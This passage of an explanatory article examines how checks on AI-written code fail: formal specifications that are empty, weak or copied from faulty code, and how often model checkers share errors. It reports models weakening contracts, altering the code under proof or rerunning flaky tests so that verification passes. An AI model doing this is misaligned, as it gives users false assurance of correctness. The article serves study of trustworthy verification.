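| The result is the largest number in the list after adding a 0 to the list | 7 | 0 | Succeeds |

A specification is *empty* if it has no postcondition, or one that every result satisfies. It is *weak* if it leaves out part of the requirement, as "not negative" does. The last row shows a *misled specification*, which describes what the faulty code does instead of what the user wanted. If someone repairs the function, the proof fails, just as a fault-enforcing test would.

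A bad precondition can also hide the fault. If the contract allows only lists without negative numbers, the verifier can prove that the faulty program meets even the correct postcondition, because the precondition excludes [−5, −3]. If no list satisfies the precondition, the verifier can prove any postcondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification that accepted every right result and rejected every wrong one in their tests, but its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle.

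### Proofs without a postcondition

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such proofs establish in practice. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a method that Li and co-authors published in 2025. In that method, a model writes a program in Dafny and revises it until the verifier accepts it, and then a tool translates it into Python.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
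|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The model was following the example in its prompt, which came from the original paper. That example has a function without a postcondition and a main program that lists the expected results for a few inputs. Dafny assumes these results during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. For most of the programs, Dafny had therefore proved basic properties, such as that the program finishes, but nothing general about the answers.

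Vempaty and colleagues attribute the misleading impression to the acceptance rate, not the method. Of the programs, 92.6% passed the ordinary HumanEval tests and 77.4% passed a stricter set, but the verifier caught few of the faulty ones. It rejected only 15 programs in all, while the stricter tests rejected 370, so its false acceptance rate was at least 96%.

The last row of the table comes from a quick automatic check that at least one postcondition mentions a function or condition defined in a separate specification file. This catches, for example, a contract that doesn't use the definition of "maximum" in that file. However, failing the check doesn't prove that a specification is meaningless. A postcondition that directly states that the result is twice the input is meaningful but fails. The check also passes a postcondition that mentions a condition from the file, even if that condition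 is always true. The 1.9% is therefore not an estimate of how many HumanEval programs had a meaningful postcondition, though that share can't be higher than 5.3%.

Missing postconditions also occur with other prompts. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications for Java programs, most of them written by six language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe.

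### Postconditions that leave something out

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the separate specification. On short Rust exercises, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests. On contest problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed.

These programs may have failed because their specifications allowed wrong results. But a correct program could also fail if the system made a mistake when translating it from Dafny to Rust or connecting it to the tests, or if the tests themselves were wrong. The researchers did not determine how many failures had each cause.

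*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an easily overlooked omission. A function had to return the shortest list in a collection. The generated postcondition required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would have allowed [9].

Their study covered 13,716 Rust programs with generated specifications. Of those the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a warning. The first check looked for impossible preconditions and postconditions that are always true, the second tested the specification on examples, and the third compared it with a reference specification. Some of the warnings were probably false, because the third check gives a warning whenever it fails to prove that the two specifications agree. Even so, testing on examples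 alone ruled out 23.6% of the accepted programs. Methods and models with higher acceptance rates did not consistently write better specifications, so acceptance rate is a poor basis for choosing between them.

### Specifications that copy faulty code

A model that sees faulty code can copy the code's mistakes into a specification, just as it can into tests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave three models the problem description and one program at a time, without saying whether the program was correct, and had them write a specification. They then used Frama-C to try to prove that the program met the specification.

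A good specification makes the proof fail when the program is wrong. The researchers also ran each specification on up to 40 test cases to see whether it accepted correct results and rejected incorrect ones.

| | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that received a faithful specification | 26.0% | 24.3% | 24.6% |
| Syntactically valid specifications for wrong programs | 727 | 513 | 490 |
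| Of these, let the wrong program through | 33 (4.5%) | 69 (13.5%) | 83 (16.9%) |
| Misled | 27 | 36 | 48 |
| Weak | 6 | 33 | 35 |

For all three models, specifications that accepted wrong programs did so more often because they copied the program's behaviour than because they required too little. GPT-5.5 made far fewer of these errors than the other two models, but 27 of its 33 came from copying. The exact split is uncertain because the automatic labels agreed only moderately with human reviewers' labels. The method also could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been faithful.

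A check that rejects most correct programs isn't useful, even if its false acceptance rate is low. The next table applies the formula for what a pass is worth, again assuming that 70% of the programs being checked are correct. A program passes only if the model writes a valid specification and Frama-C completes the proof.

| | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 25.2% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
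| Wrong programs that pass | 3.7% | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Correct among those that pass | 94% | 83% | 79% |
| Correct among those that fail | 64% | 68% | 69% |

With GPT-5.5, a pass is good evidence that a program is correct, but three quarters of correct programs don't pass. A failure therefore barely lowers the user's initial 70% confidence that the program is correct. With weak self-written tests, a failure was good evidence that the program was wrong, while a pass barely changed the user's confidence.

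GPT-5.5 gave better evidence when it reasoned informally. Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, in which the model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point in a program and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. On a sample of 557 programs, it accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the wrong ones. If we again assume that 70% of programs are correct before checking, about 97% of the programs it accepted would be correct. A proof is more rigorous than an informal judgment, but that rigor doesn't help if the model can't write the right specification.

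The false acceptance rates were low partly because the proofs were hard. For programs with nested loops, GPT-5.4-mini's specifications let through only 4 of 114 wrong programs, mainly because proofs of any kind rarely succeeded. For the simplest programs, which had no branches, they let through 29 of 67. As models get better at writing proofs, more misled specifications could pass unless the specifications also improve.

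People wrote all of these programs, so this experiment, like the one with planted faults in Python libraries, measures copied mistakes rather than shared misreadings. The researchers also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made the specifications worse.

### Repairing until the proof succeeds

When a proof fails, a model usually receives the verifier's error message and tries again. In the maximum example, it has several ways to make the error disappear:

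- start the search from the first number in the list, which repairs the function;
- weaken the postcondition to "the result is not negative";
- add a precondition that rules out negative numbers;
- rewrite the postcondition to describe what the function already does.

The verifier accepts all four. Only the first gives the user the function they asked for.

A specification that copies the code is often the easiest to prove. One contest problem defined a growing diamond of cells step by step and asked for the number of cells, which a correct program computed with a direct formula. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it put the same formula in the postcondition, and the proof succeeded at once. When it was also given the problem description, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition, which was closer to the requirement, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof.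 Across all 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications led to a proof 36.6% of the time when it was given only the code, and 25.2% when it was given the description as well. A loop that rewards successful proofs therefore favours specifications that follow the code, even when the code is wrong.

Houdini, an older tool, fills templates with many possible conditions and removes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. Misu and colleagues found that Houdini had the highest acceptance rate of the methods they tested, up to 94.2% on one set of programs. But in 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

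Repair can also help if it aims at more than getting a proof. Wang, Chen and colleagues first had the model work out the expected behaviour from the problem description alone. They then let it revise the specification in response to verifier errors, and a model acting as judge could stop the revisions even if the proof still failed. Across the three models, this raised the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs from 676 to 799, out of 2,709 attempts.

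GPT-5.5 was the exception, writing 256 faithful specifications before the repair rounds and 251 after them. Its best result came after the first round. The researchers suggest that further repair may have made its specifications match the faulty code more closely. A difference of five is too small to establish that, but it does show that more rounds of repair do not reliably improve the results.

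One way to prevent this drift is to stop the model from changing the specification. Under the prompts in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), the model may change the code and the verifier hints during repair. It may not weaken, reorder or delete the contract's clauses. The system in *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) can repair both the code and the specification. After a successful proof, it separately checks whether the contract still contains a meaningful part of the requirement.

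Freezing the specification is the simpler safeguard, but it preserves any mistake the model made at the start. If the first specification asks for the largest number among the list's elements and 0, the model will have to break correct code to satisfy it. A developer should therefore resolve a failed proof by going back to the requirement, as with a disagreement between a test and the code.

### Testing a specification with examples

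People can test a specification much as they test a program, by choosing cases where they know the answer. According to Misu and colleagues, earlier work by Endres and co-authors and by Shuvendu Lahiri, a Microsoft researcher who also worked on *Spec-Harness*, checked whether postconditions accepted the results of correct runs and rejected altered results. For the maximum function, checking that the specification accepts −3 for the list [−5, −3] and rejects 0 is enough to expose all the bad postconditions in the first table.

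A postcondition is a logical condition, so a computer can't always run it directly. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes Post2Exe, a tool that translates postconditions for Rust programs into ordinary code. The tool then runs that code on inputs paired with wrong results. Most of the wrong results come from deliberately damaged versions of a correct program. If the postcondition accepts a wrong result, it is incomplete.

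Xie and colleagues used Post2Exe to check their own benchmark of 1,006 contest problems. A coding agent had drafted most of the specifications, and experts had reviewed them. Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions, and people examined the rest. They found 60 incomplete postconditions that the earlier review had missed. In one problem, a program had to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number was absent. The postcondition also accepted −9 and −8.

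A correct program can also have a poor specification. Vempaty and colleagues applied the benchmark's checks to the contracts of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the contest problems' hidden tests. Only 535 of the contracts (40.7%) passed. The other programs may do exactly what the user wanted, but their proofs do not establish that.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests preconditions and postconditions separately, so it needs four kinds of example. The paper illustrates them with a function that returns the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number isn't there.

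| Example | A good specification | Mistake the example exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] as input | Accepts it | Requiring every number to be larger than the one before |
| The list [3, 2, 3] as input | Rejects it | Forgetting that the list must be sorted |
| Searching the first list for 24 and returning −1 | Accepts it | Allowing only numbers that are in the list |
| Searching the first list for 20 and returning 3 | Rejects it | Allowing any matching position instead of the first |

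Their benchmark has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The examples include "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs, which exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that handled every example correctly for 77.8% of the tasks, and the other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. Agarwal and colleagues also asked a language model to judge the specifications, and it missed 26% of the failures that the examples had revealed. These results are from the spring, and newer models may do better, but examples are still a more direct check than a model's judgment.

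Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it rejects everything the requirement rules out, while Xie and colleagues call such a specification complete. Readers comparing results should check how each paper defines these terms.

Misu and colleagues used the same four kinds of example to score specifications for Java. Only 35.6% of the specifications that the verifier accepted also accepted at least three quarters of the right results and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. A model can also use the separate scores to decide what to repair. For a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters, one generated postcondition required only that a lower-case letter become *some* upper-case letter. The precondition wrongly excluded characters such as "+", which the function should return unchanged. The postcondition needed to be stricter and the precondition looser,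 but a verifier can accept the whole contract without revealing either problem.

The researchers gave these scores to three coding agents, including VeriAct, which they had built for the purpose. They evaluated the final specifications on different examples, and the share of tasks with an adequate specification rose for all three agents.

| Agent | First set, without scores | First set, with scores | Second set, without scores | Second set, with scores |
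|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52% | 62% | 23% | 28% |
| Codex | 60% | 75% | 25% | 41% |
| VeriAct | 57% | 63% | 25% | 28% |

Claude Code's acceptance rate fell from 86% to 74% on the first set and from 68% to 45% on the second, because stricter postconditions are harder to prove. Anyone who looked only at the acceptance rate would have concluded that the feedback had made Claude Code worse. However, the scores are rough, because they matched the judgment of two human reviewers on 67 of 100 specifications.

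Some specifications can't be turned into a program that finishes, so Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, ask a model to prove that a specification accepts a particular result. If the model proves that a wrong result is acceptable, the specification is certainly too weak, but it may still be fine if the model can't prove that a right result is acceptable. Even for specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best model tested proved all the right examples for only 30.5% of the problems. Those models are about a year old, but a failure to find a proof would be inconclusive even with a better model.

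The expected answers in the examples must not come from the program being checked. Misu and colleagues label results as right or wrong by running a reference program, which works if the reference is correct. But if the faulty maximum function were the reference, 0 would be labeled the right answer for [−5, −3], and the specification with the same error would pass.

In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) take a similar precaution with specifications in ordinary language. They extract a specification from a finished coding session at Meta and have a new agent rebuild the code from it without seeing the original. They judge the new code by conditions drawn from the conversation, the original code and the developer's summary. They don't draw conditions from the specification because, as they point out, that would make the check circular. The method is good at finding missing details, but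 it is less likely to expose a misunderstanding already present in the original code, because the conditions are partly based on that code.

The best source of answers is the person who wants the program. They may not be able to read a formal specification, but they can say whether the largest number in [−5, −3] should be −3 or 0. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that formalizing requirements interactively helps developers get more benchmark problems right. It lists as an open problem how to choose questions without taking up too much of the user's time. It makes sense to start with inputs for which two plausible specifications require different outputs, such as an order of exactly 50 in the free-delivery program.

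### Formal statements in mathematics

Mathematicians face the same problem when they use a proof checker such as Lean, because the formal statement they prove may differ from the theorem they had in mind.

Nair and colleagues describe such a case in CLEVER, a collection of programming tasks with reference specifications in Lean. The task was to calculate the area of a triangle from its base *a* and height *h*. The reference statement amounts to this:

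```
if a = 0, then (area = 0, and if a ≠ 0, then 2 · area / a = h)
```

The intended statement was presumably this:

```
(if a = 0, then area = 0), and (if a ≠ 0, then 2 · area / a = h)
```

The first version restricts the area only when the base is 0. Nair and colleagues point out that it would allow an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3, when the correct area is 3. A function that returns 0 for every triangle would also satisfy it, and Lean would accept a proof of that.

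Lean accepted the statement as well formed because its symbols and types were in order. Substituting numbers with a known answer exposed the mistake. A mathematician can test a theorem the same way, by checking that it gives the right result in simple cases and rules out cases known to be false.

Another safeguard is to compare two versions of a statement. GPT-5.6 Sol had written its own specification for the triangle task, which correctly required the area to be *ah*/2 when neither *a* nor *h* is negative. Someone who tried to prove this version equivalent to the reference would fail and then have a reason to examine both. Assuming that the reference was right would lead them to mark the model's correct version wrong.

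A failed comparison doesn't always mean that the statements differ in meaning. In another task, the model's specification required the result to equal *x* + *y*, while the reference required the result minus *x* minus *y* to equal 0. These are plainly equivalent, but the automatic search found no proof.

Reference specifications need as much scrutiny as generated ones. Wang, Jiang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 reference specifications as suspicious, and a review found probable defects in 36 of those. After they repaired one defective reference, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed the comparison with the original turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

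A theorem's assumptions can contradict one another, just as a program's precondition can be impossible to meet. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because there are no such numbers. Mathematicians can require a second proof that at least one object satisfies all the assumptions. They can leave the steps of a long proof to a proof checker, but someone who knows the intended theorem still has to read the final statement and every definition it uses.

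## Choosing a checker that does not share the author's errors

A model's misreading of the shop's free-delivery rule can recur in the check because the checker sees the same conversation, has the same habits, or reads the same unclear rule. The table lists checkers from closest to the author to furthest away.

| Checker | Shared errors it removes | Shared errors it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
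| The same model in a new conversation | Mistakes the checker would copy from the code or earlier reasoning | The model's habits, and gaps in the requirement | More false alarms |
| Another model of the same family | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Habits from similar training, and gaps in the requirement | Little beyond the extra computing |
| A model of another family | Habits peculiar to one company's training | Mistakes most models make, and gaps in the requirement | A second supplier that sees the work |
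| A person | Mistakes most models make | Human misconceptions, and gaps the person can't settle | Time |
| A source outside any model | Misreadings of the cases it covers | Cases it doesn't cover, and errors in the source | Finding it and keeping it up to date |

Using a different model as the checker cannot fill in a case that the requirement omits, such as how the shop treats vouchers. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 27% of the judging failures it examined to ambiguous wording in the requirements.

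### A new conversation

Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort and removes the code from view. *On the risk of coding before testing* reports that this raised fault detection from 14% to 25%. Osmani reports that a separate grader with a rubric improved Claude's success at generating structured files by up to 10 points in Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The overall improvement also doesn't show whether the grader caught errors of understanding or only slips.

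However, a checker that sees only the specification may reject good work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* measured this for four recent models. Each model wrote test suites from the specification alone, and the researchers ran these tests on a correct program written by a person and on incorrect programs for the same specification.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed a wrong program |
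|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |

On these figures, Fable 5's test suites let through 87% of wrong programs but only 56% of correct ones. If 70% of all programs were correct, only 60% of those that passed would be. The share of wrong programs the suites rejected, 13%, is a rough estimate from seven projects, with an interval of 1% to 29%. Even at 29%, wrong programs would pass more often than correct ones.

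The comparison is somewhat unfair to the suites, which may reject a correct program over a detail the specification leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. The researchers also had to limit the second column to projects where the model itself had written a wrong program, but those are the projects where its user most needs the check to work.

### Checking within and across model families

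A model family is a group of related models, usually from one company and in several sizes. Lu and colleagues, who introduced verifier gain, made the broadest comparison of checks within and across families. They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and factual questions. To compare kinds of verifier, they used 21 models from four families, all trained further after learning to predict text. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families.

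Checking by the same model gave the smallest gains, checking by another model in its family gave slightly larger ones, and checking by a model from a different family gave the largest. Models that were better at solving the problems didn't gain more from checking their own answers. They accepted more of the wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

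Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the models' solutions were by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists for 132 pairs of different models. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to their own. For pairs from different families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. For pairs from the same family, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

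The gains from self-verification may be small partly because newer models already check their work as they solve a problem, so a second look by the same model has less to add. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of solutions from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The advantage of using a verifier from another model family is probably smaller than the gains suggest. A strong model that checks its own work is checking a strong solver, but the other families it checks include weaker solvers, whose work leaves more room for improvement. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 6.6 points for a solver that is right 90% of the time and by 26 points for one that is right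 half the time. The finding that verifiers accept more errors from solvers similar to themselves is better evidence of a shared weakness, although a weak solver's mistakes may also be easier to spot.

Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic and mathematics than for factual questions, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver. If both models lack a fact, using models from different companies helps little.

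### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, the figure given earlier. On the other, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on the second leaderboard but only 2.2 on the first. Accuracy mattered more on the first, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others' errors about 5.5 points more often. Models from different companies can also share errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong,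 although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) showed that all nine judge models tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

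These models are old, but the pattern holds for recent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs from the RewardBench collection. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.20. In the wider set of six leading judges, the correlation was almost the same for judges from different companies (0.42) as for judges from the same company (0.40).

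Some of this could come from mistakes in the reference labels. If 2% of the labels were wrong, every good judge would seem to get those same items wrong, and they would make up a quarter of its apparent errors. Wrong labels would affect weaker judges' correlations less, because those judges make many other mistakes.

Different AI systems can also make the same mistakes on difficult professional questions. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven leading systems unusual medical cases, and all seven missed a second fracture on one hip X-ray. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. These results support the study's remark that "asking a second vendor is not really a second opinion", but they overstate how often systems share errors in ordinary practice, because the collection consists of cases on which such systems do badly.

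Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but voting didn't reliably identify which one.

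The evidence from programs is more mixed. When Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment, 65% of pairs of faulty programs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs. The figure was only modestly lower, at 55%, for pairs from different systems. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, perhaps because they avoided the simple mistakes that weaker models have in common. The pair with the least overlap still failed together more often than expected by chance.

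Since a company name is a poor guide, one can compare the models' output directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed pairs of answers with ordinary file-compression software, first separately and then together. Compressing two answers together saves more space if they share many patterns. To remove the effects of length and choice of characters, they subtracted the saving expected from the same text in scrambled order.

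Models whose answers differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, though the association was modest (averaging −0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1). When the researchers used the measure to choose groups of five models, the groups' majority votes gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than those of other groups of similar ability. The method needs no answer key, so it can help users shortlist checkers. Trying the final choice on a small set of the user's own tasks with known answers would test it more directly.

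### One model's tests on another's code

Two experiments come closer to the case of a developer who wants one model to test another's program, but neither strongly supports switching models.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied programs that need repair after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. The models wrote test inputs before making the repairs, and the expected results came from running the old program on the old software. On the 21 tasks for which all four models had written tests, wrong repairs got through at a rate of 16.1% when the same model wrote the tests and the repair, and 18.7% when different models wrote them. The strongest model's tests worked best, whichever model had made the repair.

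That is too few tasks to show that using the same model is safer. The result makes sense, though, because a model that chooses only the inputs can't put its misreading into the expected results. A capable model that finds the right input is therefore more useful than a different model that doesn't.

In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for existing programs with small planted faults. Either Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then wrote more tests for the faults the first set missed. In the first experiment, the choice of model made no clear difference. In the second, where both models started from the same tests, Sonnet caught 78% of the remaining faults and Terra caught 18 percentage points more. The interval for that difference is 4 to 35 points, and much of the difference comes from a single run.

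A limit on output length distorted an earlier analysis by cutting off the wordier model's replies. That analysis had found an enormous advantage for using another company's model, with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵ that it was due to chance. Anyone comparing two checkers should first make sure that both were able to finish their replies.

In both experiments, an existing program determined the correct result, so neither tests the hardest case, where one model misreads a new requirement and another has to work out the expected results from the same text.

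### A weaker checker with different errors

Hossain and colleagues also measured error correlations between strong and weak judges, and found one of only 0.07 between leading and small open models. The table uses the earlier formula for two checks with different error rates to compare two ways of checking a leading model's verdict. It treats that verdict as the work and a second verdict as the check.

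| | Second leading model | Small open model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 8% | 34% |
| Error correlation with the first model | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Share of the first model's errors it disputes | 40% | 55% |
| Share of the first model's correct verdicts it disputes | 4% | 33% |
| Correct when the two agree | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| First model wrong when they disagree | 50% | 13% |

The small model catches more errors despite being wrong four times as often. But its agreement is no better evidence that a verdict is correct than the strong model's, and it disagrees with a third of the correct verdicts. A reviewer would have to check about eight of its disagreements to find one real error, compared with two for the strong model. The small model is the better choice only if missing an error is much worse than investigating a false alarm.

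Actual votes by these models support the same conclusion. On RewardBench, the three leading models reached 93.3% by majority vote. A panel of six leading and five small models reached only 91.5%, although its errors were much less correlated. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the larger panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%. The leading models were right only 71% of the time on that dataset and the small ones 65%, so adding the small ones lowered the panel members' average accuracy less than on RewardBench. A checker that differs from the author is therefore most attractive when it is nearly as accurate as a similar one.

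### A person

People make different mistakes from models, which is a good reason to involve people in checking. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that models' programming errors fell into tight clusters, while human errors varied widely. Model-written tests also missed bugs in human-written programs more often than bugs in model-written programs.

People don't necessarily write better tests than models. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared the two on 29 real bugs in Python projects. The people's tests caught five and a model's caught 20, but the comparison favours the model, because it received information related to each bug while the people had been writing general-purpose tests. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi and Luo, 2026) found that both people and models tend to test normal inputs and leave out unusual values and errors. Models handled limits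 they could infer directly from the material they were given but struggled with those they couldn't.

A person is most useful as a checker when they know something that isn't in the requirement, as the shop's owner does but a hired tester may not. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for using specifications written by people as the outside standard. It cites an industrial trial in which developers accepted 91% more of the review comments from a model that worked from such specifications than from an ordinary AI reviewer. This suggests that the developers found the comments useful, but they could have been wrong to accept some of them.

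People can't read everything that agents produce, so it makes sense for people to settle the requirements and a few important results. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (nikomatsakis, 2026) describes a small tool for this, Habeas Codicem. It instructs an agent to confirm the requirements before starting work and to ask the user before changing one. For each requirement, the agent then records its argument that the program complies, along with the code and tests it relied on. If any of these change, an automatic check fails until the agent has reconsidered the argument.

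The written explanation also lets other agents repeat the review later. But the tool can check only that the explanation exists and lists current material, not whether its reasoning is right. If the user approved "more than 50" by mistake, every later agent would start from the same wrong rule.

### Comparison with an existing system

The remaining options rely partly on something other than a model or a reviewer. In a *differential test*, the developer runs an old and a new system on the same inputs and looks for differences. Osmani recommends it for moving software to a new platform, where most behaviour should stay the same. Suppose the shop is replacing a website that has always charged correctly. If the two versions charge 0 and 5 for an order of 50, the developer can rely on the old site's charge instead of asking the model which one the rule requires.

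The model can still choose inputs that miss the fault, such as orders of 80 and 20, which cost the same under both versions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, checks that used only typical inputs let through 41% of possible wrong repairs. Adding one input, which the researchers chose by reading the new software's change notes, reduced this to 6.5%. Three inputs from a model that saw those notes and the visible requirements, but not the repair, did almost as well (7.0%).

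The model can also misjudge which differences are acceptable. Because the new system should sometimes behave differently, Osmani suggests a list of approved changes. But in one of the researchers' examples, Python's new `sum()` gives more accurate totals that no longer match those stored in a company's accounts. A model could reasonably call that an improvement, although the company needs its records to agree. When Chen and colleagues kept only the inputs for which the model said the old result still applied, the share of wrong repairs that went undetected rose from 7.0% to 15.7%, because the model had wrongly excluded some of the inputs that revealed the problem.

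Even with a good input, the checks missed some errors. The researchers added wrong repairs that matched the old program on typical inputs, and about 15% to 17% of these passed the improved checks. In a separate experiment, where models wrote complete programs, the additional input reduced the false acceptance rate for two open models from 52% and 65% to about 11%. For the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate fell only from 71% to 48%. Luna's mistakes were harder to catch, though it made so few that its figures are uncertain.

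As with tests that record current behaviour, an existing system can't help with new features and can pass on its own faults.

### General properties and random inputs

A *property test* states something that should hold for every input, so nobody has to work out the expected result for each one. Software then tries thousands of inputs to find an exception. Osmani's examples include "account balance can never become negative" and the rule that encoding and then decoding a message should return the original.

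Osmani argues that the generated inputs don't share the bias of the agent that wrote the code. This is true, but the agent may also have written the property being tested, which could then share its bias. The table shows how several properties perform on the faulty delivery program.

| Property | Result for the faulty program |
|---|---|
| The charge is always 0 or 5 | Passes |
| A larger order never costs more to deliver | Passes |
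| Every order above 50 has free delivery | Passes |
| Every order of 50 or more has free delivery | Fails if the software tries 50 |

The first two are true and useful but too general to expose the mistake. The third repeats the misreading. Only the fourth can catch the mistake, and a model that has misunderstood the rule is unlikely to write that one. The encoding example has a similar gap. A program that writes and reads dates with the month first will always recover the original date, but a partner's system may expect the day first and read 3 April as 4 March.

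Random inputs can also miss a narrow fault. If the testing software picks order totals evenly from 0.01 to 200.00, there are 20,000 possibilities, and 1,000 random orders have less than a 5% chance of including exactly 50. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a program that failed on 419 of their million inputs had about a 92% chance of passing the 200 random acceptance tests. A tester would need about 7,150 random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting one of those failures. Manually adding the limits stated in the requirement as test inputs takes less work.

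### Using the whole program

An *end-to-end test* goes through a complete task as a user would, for example by putting an item in a basket, paying and reaching the confirmation page. Osmani would choose these tests first because they are "difficult to fool". They catch failures that tests of separate parts miss, such as a payment form that doesn't load even though every calculation is right. A screenshot can also show which step went wrong.

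But a working checkout can still charge the wrong amount. If an agent buys goods worth 50, sees a delivery charge of 5 and reaches the confirmation page, it will find nothing wrong, even if the charge should have been different. Osmani says tests of separate parts can pass while the feature is broken, because neither the agent nor the test covers the full task. An end-to-end test will also pass with the wrong charge if the agent misread the delivery rule, unless the expected charge comes from another source. Osmani suggests giving agents a list of features with expected results, which would work if someone who knows the shop's rules had confirmed the list.

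These tests are also slower, and they sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, such as a page that loads slowly. Osmani warns that agents learn from unreliable tests to rerun them instead of repairing the code. Testing a few complete purchases, including one at each important limit, is therefore more practical than testing hundreds.

### Real examples and hidden scenarios

Real examples can contain information that nobody wrote down. A receipt for an order of exactly 50 with free delivery would show that the threshold includes 50, and one with a voucher might show how vouchers affect it. But most past orders are ordinary, so a random sample may contain neither. Receipts may also reflect an old rule or a clerk's mistake. If a model selects and cleans the examples, it may discard the one surprising receipt as an error, so a person should check what it removes. Receipts also contain personal data,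 which the team may not be allowed to send to a model.

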